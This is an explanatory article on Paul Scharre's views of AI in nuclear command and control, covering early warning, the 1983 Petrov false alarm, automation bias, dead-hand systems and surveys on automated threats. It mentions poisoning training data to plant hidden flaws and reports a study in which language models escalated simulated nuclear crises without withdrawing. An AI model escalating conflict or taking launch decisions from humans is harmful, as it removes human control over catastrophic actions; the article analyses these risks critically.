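# Paul Scharre on artificial intelligence and nuclear command, control and stability

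## Scharre's work on nuclear weapons and how launch decisions are made

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst who has written and spoken since 2018 about automation and artificial intelligence (AI) in the control of nuclear weapons. He accepts AI for narrow jobs whose results people can check, such as spotting mobile missile launchers in images. He opposes using it to predict whether an attack is coming or to shape the decision to launch, and he wants the nuclear powers to agree that humans will keep that decision. He does not think keeping a person involved is enough, because people tend to go along with machines they have learned to trust.

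Scharre served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan before working at the Pentagon. In his first book, *Army of None*, he recalls leading the Pentagon group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons. The policy, published in 2012, did not ban them. According to TIME, he left in 2013 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where he is now executive vice president. His second book, *Four Battlegrounds*, is about the contest between the United States and China over AI. He told TIME that his worry about accidents with powerful AI puts him in a minority among national-security people, who tend to care more about staying ahead of competitors.

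His main statements on nuclear weapons and AI, in order:

- In the 2018 book, Scharre asks what a machine would have done in place of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile alarm in 1983.
- On the Future of Life Institute's *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2018), a September podcast, he describes the automation that nuclear forces already use.
- Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a December paper, argue that countries afraid of losing their arsenals to a first strike are likeliest to accept risky automation.
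- Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a January article, ask the Pentagon to spell out what human control of nuclear weapons requires in practice.
- At CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held on 24 January by a Washington think tank, he speaks against relying more on AI in nuclear decisions.
- In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a long-form podcast, he sorts the uses of AI he would allow from those he would not.
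- Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, return in June to their 2024 article.

The debate is the harshest of these and the least reliable guide to Scharre's settled view. One speaker argued each side of the motion, and Scharre's opponent admitted exaggerating a little for the occasion. In the interview and the 2024 article, Scharre grants that AI could make nuclear war less likely if militaries use it well.

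### From a sensor to an order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the sensors, people, procedures and communication links that a country uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit the order. In *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) follows the American system through an imagined Russian first strike.

Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket engine's plume, and Hays expects them to give the first sign of a ballistic missile attack. Minutes later, the missiles should come into view of ground radars, including sites in Alaska, Greenland and Britain that watch the routes over the pole. Before it believes a warning, the United States wants "dual phenomenology", meaning that two independent sensing methods based on different physics agree that an attack is under way. Sunlight on a cloud can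 look like a rocket flame to an infrared sensor, for example, but radar would not detect a missile there.

Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack makes false alarms less likely but missed attacks more likely. As a hypothetical example, suppose satellites and radars each raise a false alarm on one night in a thousand, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong on the same night only once in a million nights. But if each would also miss one real attack in a hundred, a country that requires warnings from both will miss about one in fifty. The protection against false alarms also lasts only as long as the two systems' errors are unrelated.

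Next, officers assess the data in a series of conferences over secure lines. In the early ones, they try to determine whether the warning is genuine. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. They follow a script to confirm the details and go through the options.

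The president alone can order a nuclear strike. A military aide stays nearby with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and picks a prepared option, or one that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis. The command centre in the Pentagon then turns his choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and sends it by several routes at once. These include radio, satellite and aircraft that trail long wire antennas to reach submerged submarines. If the ground command posts are destroyed, crews on those aircraft can launch the land-based missiles.

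All of this has to happen while the missile is in flight. Sarah Mineiro, Scharre's opponent in the CSIS debate, put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at around 25 to 30 minutes. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning, depending on the missile's launch point and flight path, and only minutes for some weapons fired from submarines. The president has only the time left after allowing for detection, confirmation, conferences, sending the order and launching the missiles. A defender cannot slow an incoming warhead, so the only way to give the president longer is to shorten the other steps. This is the best argument for automation in NC3, and Scharre accepts it. He told 80,000 Hours that automation would be "really valuable" if it bought time and also made the information more reliable. The second condition matters more, because extra time is worth very little if the information is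 wrong.

### Launch on warning and nuclear stability

The deadline applies only to a leader who wants to fire before the enemy's warheads land, a policy strategists call launch on warning. The policy is attractive because missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, and a leader who waits may lose them. The danger is that the leader must decide from sensor readings alone, since nothing has exploded yet.

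Instead of launching on warning, Hays writes, a leader can respond after the first detonations or ride out the whole attack and then retaliate. American plans contain elements of all three options, and the government deliberately leaves adversaries unsure which it would follow. Waiting makes sense only for a country with a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a nuclear attack for it to retaliate. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles serve this purpose because they are hard to find. Scharre thinks enough of the American and Russian arsenals should survive a first strike to allow retaliation, but that a large strike could still leave the victim badly disadvantaged, so the temptation to launch on warning remains.

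On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Scharre traced the idea of nuclear stability to the 1950s, when American strategists saw that a Soviet first strike could wipe out US aircraft on airfields in Europe. Knowing this, the Americans might launch the aircraft early in a crisis. The Soviets could anticipate that, which gave them a reason to strike even earlier, even if neither side wanted a war. Horowitz and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling's definition of stability, which holds that a balance is stable only when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

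The risk of an accident also depends on how confident a government is in its second strike. A confident government can investigate an alarm, whereas one that fears for its arsenal may feel it has to act on the alarm. The same computer error is therefore more dangerous in some countries than in others, so any assessment of AI in nuclear forces has to consider which country's forces they are.

Even a country with a secure arsenal faces what specialists call the always/never dilemma: its nuclear weapons must always work when the leader properly orders their use and never go off otherwise. An adversary who doubts that launch orders will get through may take more risks, which weakens deterrence. A weapon that goes off without a proper order could start a war. Most safeguards against an unauthorised launch add a step that can block an authorised one, and the two-sensor rule involves a similar trade-off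 in attack warning. Horowitz and colleagues quote the political scientist Scott Sagan, who thought it effectively impossible to meet both demands in full. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre allowed that AI might help with both at once "if you do it right".

### Where the machines already are

Much of this process has been automated for decades. In early warning, computers pick out and label objects of interest in satellite and radar data, then pass them to an operator. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's warning systems as semi-automated, a term already in use in the early 1950s, when the United States began work on the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air-defence network against Soviet bombers. Software can also quickly give missiles new targets. To send launch orders, the Soviet Union built rockets that would fly over its territory and beam launch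 codes down to the silos. It also reportedly built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if its leaders were dead. Stealth bombers need computers to stay in the air, but their crews control the release of weapons.

Scharre said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that people make all the decisions about using nuclear weapons, but may base them on information that automated processes have already filtered. A newer, more capable filter would not change the formal chain of command.

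This is why he finds the usual terms for human control inadequate. With a human "in the loop", a system cannot act until a person decides that it should. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. In a 2018 Carnegie Council talk on his book *Army of None*, he gave the example of the guns and missiles that defend warships. Sailors normally decide when these fire, but they can switch them to a mode in which the machine shoots at any incoming object with the right speed, altitude and radar signature. At least 30 countries had similar defences. In the United States, nuclear launches still require a human in the loop. But that means only that a person must act, however little that person has seen or understood, and Depp and Scharre ask whether an officer who just carries an algorithm's recommendation to the president would count.

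### Rules and learning

In this debate, "AI" covers two different kinds of software, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up. Rule-based software, which Horowitz and colleagues call "first wave" AI, follows if-then instructions that experts wrote by hand. Airliner autopilots work this way. A simple warning program might have a rule to sound an alarm if a hot object climbs faster than a certain speed. Such programs are dependable in predictable settings but often do badly in situations the experts did not foresee.

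Machine learning replaces handwritten rules with examples. Engineers show a program thousands of labelled images, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The trained program can recognise things that no one could define in rules. Horowitz and colleagues described three failures peculiar to machine learning: an enemy can craft inputs that make the program confidently misidentify what it sees, someone can corrupt the training data, and the program may learn something other than what its designers intended.

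The 2019 paper is mostly about rule-based software. It describes machine learning as too immature to run high-risk tasks without human control and predicts that cautious bureaucracies will be slow to adopt it for nuclear work. In the interview six years later, Scharre talks mainly about machine learning, and his distinction between good and bad uses depends on how learned systems are tested. Engineers can check an image classifier against photographs of real launchers and count its errors, but they have no record of surprise nuclear attacks with which to train or test a program that predicts them.

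The two military cases Scharre returns to most often are the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Both predate modern machine learning. They are good evidence of how people respond to automated alarms, but much weaker evidence of whether a current model would interpret an alarm correctly. He has to rely on newer cases for that, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

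The double meaning also inflates claims about how much nuclear forces already use AI. At the CSIS debate, Mineiro said that AI tools are already used in almost all of NC3, from chip design to the analysis of missile-warning data. She was using a definition from US law that covers any machine-based system able to make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. Plenty of old software meets that definition, so her claim can be true even if no learned model has played any part in launch decisions.

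Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should extend the two-sensor principle to AI as a safeguard, using two systems with different algorithms and training data. This safeguard would probably protect less well than a second sensor does. A radar and an infrared satellite share almost no weaknesses, but the neural networks in wide use in 2019 were all vulnerable to deceptive inputs, and an input that fools one might fool the other.

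### The Pentagon's priorities in 2026

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much machine learning is now entering the American system, since even the rules for certifying NC3 equipment are secret. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. Work continues, for example on using AI for NC3 cybersecurity, but the department is focused on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions.

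That is an informed judgement about priorities, but it fits awkwardly with what the nuclear command had said a year earlier. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with AI subordinate to people. Both can be right, because Cotton was describing an intention, not a working system. There is certainly room for AI in the NC3 network, which Hays describes as moving from analogue to digital equipment, including new communications satellites that its planners designed with later AI in mind.

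AI could also influence nuclear decisions indirectly, through intelligence analysis. This is among the areas where the Pentagon is pushing AI hardest, and Scharre and Depp note that it used AI for that purpose in recent operations in Iran. In 2024 they presumed that AI-assisted intelligence would inform decisions about nuclear use. If they were right, a president could receive a warning shaped by machine learning well before the Pentagon makes nuclear AI a priority.

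## Early warning, false alarms and the Petrov case

Scharre's main example of what a machine might get wrong is a false alarm at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow on 26 September 1983. It came at a bad moment. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean passenger jet three weeks earlier, and the United States was about to put new missiles in Europe.

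The Soviet military had also just begun to rely on a new satellite warning system called Oko ("eye"). Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Soviet ground radars could give leaders as much as 15 minutes' warning, and that the satellites were an attempt to extend that to perhaps 30. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle from high above northern Europe, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and less sunlight reflected from clouds and the ground would reach the sensors.

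Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer who had to judge the satellites' warnings, gave his account thirty years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren howled and the word "launch" appeared on a big red screen. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second launch, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the wording changed to "missile strike".

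Petrov had information that the computer lacked. The system was new, and he didn't trust it. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Even the strength of the alert bothered him, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he wasn't sure that one could pass them all in those conditions. Other operators told him they had registered no missiles. He still put the odds that the alert was false at only 50–50. He phoned army headquarters, reported a malfunction and waited, and after 23 minutes nothing had exploded.

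Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden and colleagues think that the sun, the satellite and the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up near the autumn equinox, and that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The designers had chosen the satellite's edge-on view to keep sunlight out, but in this alignment it produced a burst of sunlight. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

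### Where the accounts differ

Accounts differ on how Petrov checked the warning. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov called the early-warning radar crews, who saw nothing. The BBC's account refers to "satellite radar operators" in a support service. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a check of the satellite's own picture, which did not confirm a launch. The difference matters because of the timing. In the version retold in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Petrov decided in under five minutes. If the ground radars could see a missile only for the last 15 minutes of a half-hour flight, they would have seen nothing by then even in a real attack.

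Accounts also disagree about how close the world came to war. The BBC's article says a retaliatory strike would have been "almost certain" if Petrov had passed the warning on. Podvig thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. The alarm had apparently reached the General Staff automatically, and officers there would probably have recognised it as false whatever Petrov did. Podvig argues that, at worst, the leadership would have issued a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for a launch order without giving one, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

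Podvig's version is more convincing because he works from how the Soviet command system operated, though he admits that the record is fragmentary. His account weakens the popular lesson that one man's judgement kept an error from starting a war. If he is right, the Soviet policy of waiting for explosions before retaliating was a more important safeguard than Petrov. That policy may not last, since Russian doctrine has mentioned nuclear use in response to reliable data of a missile launch since 2020. Podvig doubts, however, that launch on warning has become the preferred option.

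### What a machine would have done

In a passage of *Army of None* quoted by a reviewer for AI and Faith, Scharre asks what a machine would have done in Petrov's place and answers that it would have done "whatever it was programmed to do", without understanding the consequences. At the CSIS debate seven years later, he changed "programmed" to "trained". This answer alone doesn't show that a machine would have made the wrong decision, because an engineer could have programmed it to distrust a five-missile attack. Scharre's argument depends on why nobody could program or train such a machine well enough to rely on it.

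The first difficulty is that, according to Horowitz and colleagues, there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. Intelligence services can track a large mobilisation, but they cannot directly observe what leaders intend, and those leaders may not have decided yet. A country preparing to strike first may also look much like one preparing to respond because it fears a strike. Experts writing rules for a warning program would therefore be guessing at the signs, and a machine-learning program could at best report that something was unusual.

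Without data, nobody can test the system either. It might run for years in peacetime, earn its users' trust and then fail in a crisis, when its inputs are unlike any it has processed before. Systems that perform well in familiar conditions but fail suddenly in unfamiliar ones are called brittle. Scharre compares this to self-driving cars that handled some roads well and then, without warning, drove into concrete barriers and parked cars.

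Opacity makes such a failure hard to catch. If a system estimates the chance of an attack at 70 per cent, a president will want to know why, but a neural network's answer emerges from an enormous number of connections that nobody can read like lines of code. A language model can offer a reason, but Scharre points out that the reason may not describe how the model reached its answer. An enemy could also corrupt the training data to plant a hidden flaw, and the system would behave normally until the enemy exploited it.

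Finally, Scharre argues that a machine cannot grasp the stakes. He told the CSIS audience that it will never "feel sick to its stomach" about getting this wrong. This is the weakest part of his case. Designers can make a machine cautious by requiring more evidence before it reports an attack, even if it feels nothing. Dread doesn't guarantee caution in people, either. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm.

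Scharre's historical example of attack prediction is VRYAN, a computer program that the KGB developed during the Cold War. It tracked the balance of forces between the superpowers and was meant to show Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Its inputs included the amount of blood in American blood banks and the locations of senior officials. But KGB officers had an incentive to file reports, and they tended to send reports that fitted their leaders' belief that Washington wanted a first-strike advantage. The program turned those reports into assessments that confirmed the leaders' fears. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the leaders, many of them trained as engineers, may have found its numbers more credible than other analysis. Soviet fears peaked in 1983 during Able Archer, a NATO command exercise, when Moscow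 allegedly raised the readiness of some forces.

VRYAN is good evidence that a prediction system can make bad information seem objective. It is weaker evidence against using computers, because biased reports would have misled human analysts too.

### One real alarm in a thousand

A made-up example, not one of Scharre's, gives an idea of how accurate a warning system has to be. Suppose that an attack comes on one day in a million, that the system never misses an attack, and that it misreads one quiet day in a thousand. The chance that a given alarm is real is then:

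0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

In a million days the system will raise about a thousand false alarms and one real one, even though it is right on 99.9 per cent of days. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the system could misread only one quiet day in a million, or roughly one every 2,700 years. Engineers cannot confirm an error rate that low by running the system and waiting.

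The result depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack on a given day to one in a thousand, the same alarm is real about half the time. Petrov's 50–50 estimate would have been correct for someone who thought an attack that night was about as likely as a malfunction. Much of what he knew concerned those two likelihoods rather than the sensor reading. A prediction program like VRYAN is meant to estimate the chance of an attack, but the data needed for that estimate are missing.

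### Trusting the machine too much

Scharre argues that automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence, is a problem even when the machine only advises and a person decides. In flight-simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues cite, people using very good but imperfect automation missed problems that it failed to flag, and followed it when their training suggested that the plane might be in danger.

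The American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War in 2003 had humans in the loop. Their operators had the final say on firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot community. Automation bias was one part of what Depp and Scharre describe as a complex mix of human and technical failures, which included the operators' incomplete understanding of the system. Patriot crews now train on similar scenarios, so the Army at least thinks people can learn to be more sceptical.

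People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better, and lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after a mistake. But Petrov's suspicion of a new system helped him. Podvig finds that Soviet operators generally thought their warning systems unreliable and interpreted strange signals with that in mind. This complicates efforts to improve early warning with AI, because a better system will raise fewer false alarms but its operators will be readier to believe the ones that remain.

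The wording of an alert can affect how an officer interprets it. Petrov's screen displayed "missile strike", although the satellite had detected only a flash. Horowitz and colleagues would have preferred the screen to read "flash", because that leaves the interpretation to the officer. Depp and Scharre give a similar example of a program trained to spot missiles being fuelled. An alert that reads "fueling" may prompt an analyst to look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" already includes a conclusion that might be wrong. The drawback of the more literal wording is that the officer needs time to work out what a flash means.

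Depp and Scharre also ask whether people should see the raw data behind an algorithm's conclusion. Two past false alarms suggest that they should. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape of a massive Soviet attack into a computer at the American command centre in Cheyenne Mountain, and missile crews began preparing to launch. American leaders discovered the mistake by looking at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes another alarm the following year, when a single failed chip made command posts display random numbers of attacking missiles, and officers again checked the raw data.

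### Mineiro's case and the uses Scharre accepts

At CSIS, Sarah Mineiro defended the motion that the United States should increase its reliance on AI to enhance decision-making in NC3. She pointed to the AI already in use and argued that AI could sort sensor data and work out flight paths faster than people can, giving a president more time to think. She said it could also help with war games and planning. She excluded automated release of weapons, and said that AI became less appropriate as the process moved towards a counterstrike.

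Scharre did not object to using AI to design chips or to autopilots on aircraft. These are repeatable tasks with good data, and landing a plane works the same way in war as in peace. He objected to using AI in nuclear decisions or in the information that feeds them. A system that gets the right answer 80 or 90 per cent of the time may be useful in medicine, he said, but not for nuclear decisions. He also doubted that faster processing would give leaders more time to decide. If they don't know whether to believe an algorithm's prediction, they may spend the minutes they gained arguing about the algorithm.

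But Scharre was arguing one side of a set motion in the CSIS debate. A year earlier, he and Depp had said AI could reduce nuclear risk in early warning, and even in the debate he ended by endorsing computer vision to find mobile missile launchers.

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he would accept a second, more unusual use, in which officers facing an alarm ask an AI system to make the case that it is false. Engineers would deliberately bias the system towards finding innocent explanations, such as a training tape, a scientific rocket or a broken sensor. Such a system might have helped in January 1995, when Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached them. The drawback is that the system would also produce innocent explanations for a real attack, and automation bias might lead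 officers to believe them. A country with a secure second strike can accept that risk more easily.

Mineiro and Scharre disagree less than the format suggests, but their positions leave open whether AI should identify missiles. Mineiro would class deciding that a streak of infrared light is a missile as data processing, while Scharre would worry because the result informs a launch decision. He has reason to worry, since the Soviet program that failed in 1983 was doing this job. Yet his missing-data argument is much weaker here than it is for predicting an enemy's intentions. Militaries have observed many rocket launches, and Forden and colleagues report that by 2000 the Russians had more than 15 years of data on the natural phenomena that fool their sensors. Engineers can therefore test whether a program recognises a rocket, but they have no comparable test for whether it recognises that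 a war is starting.

### Would a rule have been enough?

A very simple program might have matched Petrov by reporting an attack only after radar confirmed the satellite warning. This two-sensor principle would have given the right answer in 1983, but it would have meant waiting until the missiles came within radar range, which would have lost most of the extra time that the satellites provided. Another rule could have treated any attack of fewer than, say, fifty missiles as suspect.

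Such rules are easy to write once the answer is known. In 1995 the sensors disagreed in the opposite way. Radar showed a rocket that resembled a submarine-launched Trident missile, while the satellites detected no launches from the American missile fields. A rule that required both would have dismissed that alarm too. But Russia's satellites could not reliably watch the oceans from which Tridents would come, so the same rule might also have dismissed a real attack. Someone has to judge whether a missing detection is evidence against an attack, and that takes the kind of understanding of context that Scharre attributes to people.

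One night in 1983 cannot establish how reliable people are, but Podvig's other cases help a little. In January 1978 a Soviet commander showing a party official round a radar site ran a simulated Chinese attack without telling his superiors. The alarm reached the General Staff, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent some thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert, and staff at all but one recognised the error.

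That is encouraging, but every one of these alarms was false, so an officer who dismissed all alarms out of habit would have as good a record as one with excellent judgement. Nobody knows how well people would recognise a real attack because, like machines, they have had none to learn from. Scharre's case for people therefore depends on their being better than machines at applying general knowledge to an unfamiliar situation.

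### Language models in Petrov's chair

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, challenged him on this. She said a hard-coded system might well have failed in 1983, but language models seem to know what is at stake, can reason about why anyone would launch only five missiles, and can learn to be cautious. Scharre replied, "They might, maybe," and said the question was how reliably they would do it. Rodriguez largely accepted this, since a model that reasons well about Petrov's alarm might fail on one with different details.

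This is a better argument than the one he made at CSIS in January 2025, when he said that humans can respond flexibly to novel conditions "and AI can't". By late 2026 that was too sweeping, because language models often handle novel questions well. But the same model can give a different answer when someone repeats or rewords a question, so one sensible verdict on Petrov's alarm would not prove much. Engineers would have to give the model many versions of that night, changing the number of missiles, the radar reports and the political background, and count how often it went wrong.

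The same test applies to the image analysis that Scharre accepts. His case for it rests on specialised classifiers that engineers have tried on pictures of real launchers. That case would not justify giving the job to a general-purpose model just because the model writes intelligently about missiles.

A model can reason well about strategy without being cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. He found their strategic reasoning sophisticated, but the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not stop them from escalating. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. All-out strategic attacks occurred rarely. Even under acute pressure, no model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

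That should worry anyone who expects a model's knowledge of the stakes to make it careful. Payne's study tests early warning only indirectly, because his models were choosing moves against an opponent, whereas Petrov had to decide whether an opponent had attacked at all. Researchers could test models on Petrov's task using recorded false alarms, but they would have to make up the examples of real attacks.

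## Dead-hand systems, nuclear-armed drones and the fear of a first strike

A country that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war may want a dead hand, a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union reportedly built one, called Perimeter, in the 1980s.

Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct how it worked largely from interviews with former Soviet officers:

1. The leadership switches Perimeter on during a crisis.
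2. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors watch for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If no order to halt arrives, it waits for a set period, which accounts put at anything from about 15 minutes to an hour.
5. It then passes launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
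6. The officers launch the communication rockets that send launch codes to the missile silos.

On this account a person still makes the final decision, but he is a fairly junior officer who would never normally hold that authority.

Former officials disagree about how much of this existed. Some said the Soviet Union studied a dead hand, and possibly developed one, but never put it into service. They may have meant a fully automatic version with no officers in the bunker. Others said the system was active but were vague about how much it did by itself. Depp and Scharre note that senior Russian officials called Perimeter "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018. Those remarks make it likely that something was built, though Russia has a reason to advertise a dead hand whether or not it works well.

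The Soviet Union kept its dead-hand system, Perimeter, secret from the Americans, so it could not deter them from attacking. According to former Soviet officers, its purpose was to influence the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who thinks a first strike could kill him before he gives an order has a strong reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. If he trusts that retaliation will follow even if he is dead, he can wait to see whether the warning is real.

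### What could go wrong

Depp and Scharre accept that Perimeter could in theory give leaders more time, but they object that it also makes it easier for an accident to end in nuclear war.

Perimeter's trigger is much stricter than the satellite alarm that Petrov faced in 1983. Sunlight reflecting off clouds caused that alarm, and it wouldn't have triggered Perimeter even if the system had been switched on, because sunlight doesn't shake the ground or release radiation. The danger comes from a real nuclear explosion that isn't the start of an all-out attack, such as an accident with one of the country's own warheads during a crisis. Normally the General Staff would investigate. With Perimeter on, silence from the General Staff counts as evidence that its members are dead, but a nuclear explosion can also cut communications while leaving them alive. One explosion can therefore cause both the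 check for an attack and the check for surviving commanders to give the wrong result.

That leaves the officer in the bunker as the last safeguard. Petrov could telephone other people and ask what they saw, but this officer gets his authority because the lines to his superiors are dead, and the system has in effect already classified that silence as the result of an attack.

Depp and Scharre therefore want the United States to declare that it will never build a dead hand, or any standing order to launch that relies partly on an algorithm. Pentagon policy already appears to rule out such systems, but the two want an explicit commitment. If new weapons threaten American forces, Depp and Scharre would have the country strengthen its second-strike capability instead.

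### An American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, American specialists in nuclear deterrence, took the opposite side in August 2019. Their article, reprinted as Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, begins with the shrinking time a president has to decide. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but ballistic missiles take about half an hour or less. The article quotes a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles, which fly low and take roundabout routes, might arrive without warning and destroy the command system.

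Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They point out that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the AI system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives, all of which they thought had drawbacks. The United States could build a stronger second strike, for instance by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack seemed imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that the adversaries faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. They thought relying on a second strike would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of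 the leadership before responding.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. This fairly describes the fourth option, but Lowther and McGiffin's article as a whole was more tentative. They wrote that AI was "no panacea", that nobody can train it on repeated nuclear wars as engineers trained a program to play Go, and that choosing this option was not their main concern. Lowther later explained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that they had picked a provocative title to draw readers in. The response was mostly critical. One reply in War on the Rocks, which had published the original article, called an autonomous nuclear command system "a recipe for disaster".

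The time pressure they describe is real, but it doesn't justify automating the response. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes, so an attacker would have to launch it from fairly near the target to hit within that time. Submarines have been able to threaten coastal targets at short notice for decades. An automated response also wouldn't save the people under the first strike, because it launches American missiles without stopping the incoming ones. It can deter an attack by convincing an enemy beforehand that retaliation is certain, but weapons that survive an attack can do that too if someone can still order their use.

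The proposal is also riskier than Perimeter. The Soviet system reportedly waited for a nuclear explosion and then handed the decision to a person. The proposed American system would act while the attack was still on its way, so a false alarm like the one in 1983 could set it off, and the article describes no officer who could refuse.

### Making threats believable

Another argument for automation is that it makes threats more credible, including those a sane leader would have little reason to carry out. If Russia attacked a NATO country and threatened nuclear war against anyone who intervened, NATO might assume Russia was bluffing, because carrying out the threat would invite its own destruction. The threat would be harder to dismiss if Russia's leader had handed the decision to a computer, which would not be deterred by that prospect.

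Strategists compare automating a nuclear launch decision to a move in chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver knows that he can no longer turn. Horowitz and colleagues answered in 2019 that automation depends on software, which is hard to show to an enemy. A country that automated its launch decision would be like a driver who has torn out his wheel but can't throw it from the car, so he can't steer and his opponent doesn't know it.

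Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author on that paper, later tested the credibility argument with the political scientist Joshua Schwartz. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) surveyed two samples of the British public and a group of Members of Parliament (MPs). They published a revised version as *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

Respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version humans would decide whether to launch, and in the other Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Members of the public saw one version, chosen at random, and MPs saw both in random order. The table gives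 the effect of automating the threat.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
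| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the human-controlled one. The description of the automated threat stated explicitly that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second survey dropped this statement, and the effect of automation on people's willingness to defy Russia could no longer be distinguished from chance.

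The MPs' answers are harder to interpret, because automation made them more willing to back down but did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Either is possible, but the difference of nine percentage points amounts to only about ten people in a group of 117.

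### What the surveys can show

The two versions of the story differed only in who controlled the launch, so the public surveys are good evidence that automation itself changed people's answers. They are also somewhat relevant to policy, since leaders pay attention to what voters will support. But the respondents were not frightened, short of sleep or responsible for the outcome. A real government would decide after days of gathering intelligence and debating, and could look for ways to disable the system or negotiate its removal. The study also covers only one country's reaction to one imagined crisis.

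The surveys also bypass Horowitz and colleagues' doubt that a country could prove it had automated its launch decision. Both versions told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version added that the system was switched on. The results therefore show what might happen if a country could provide such proof.

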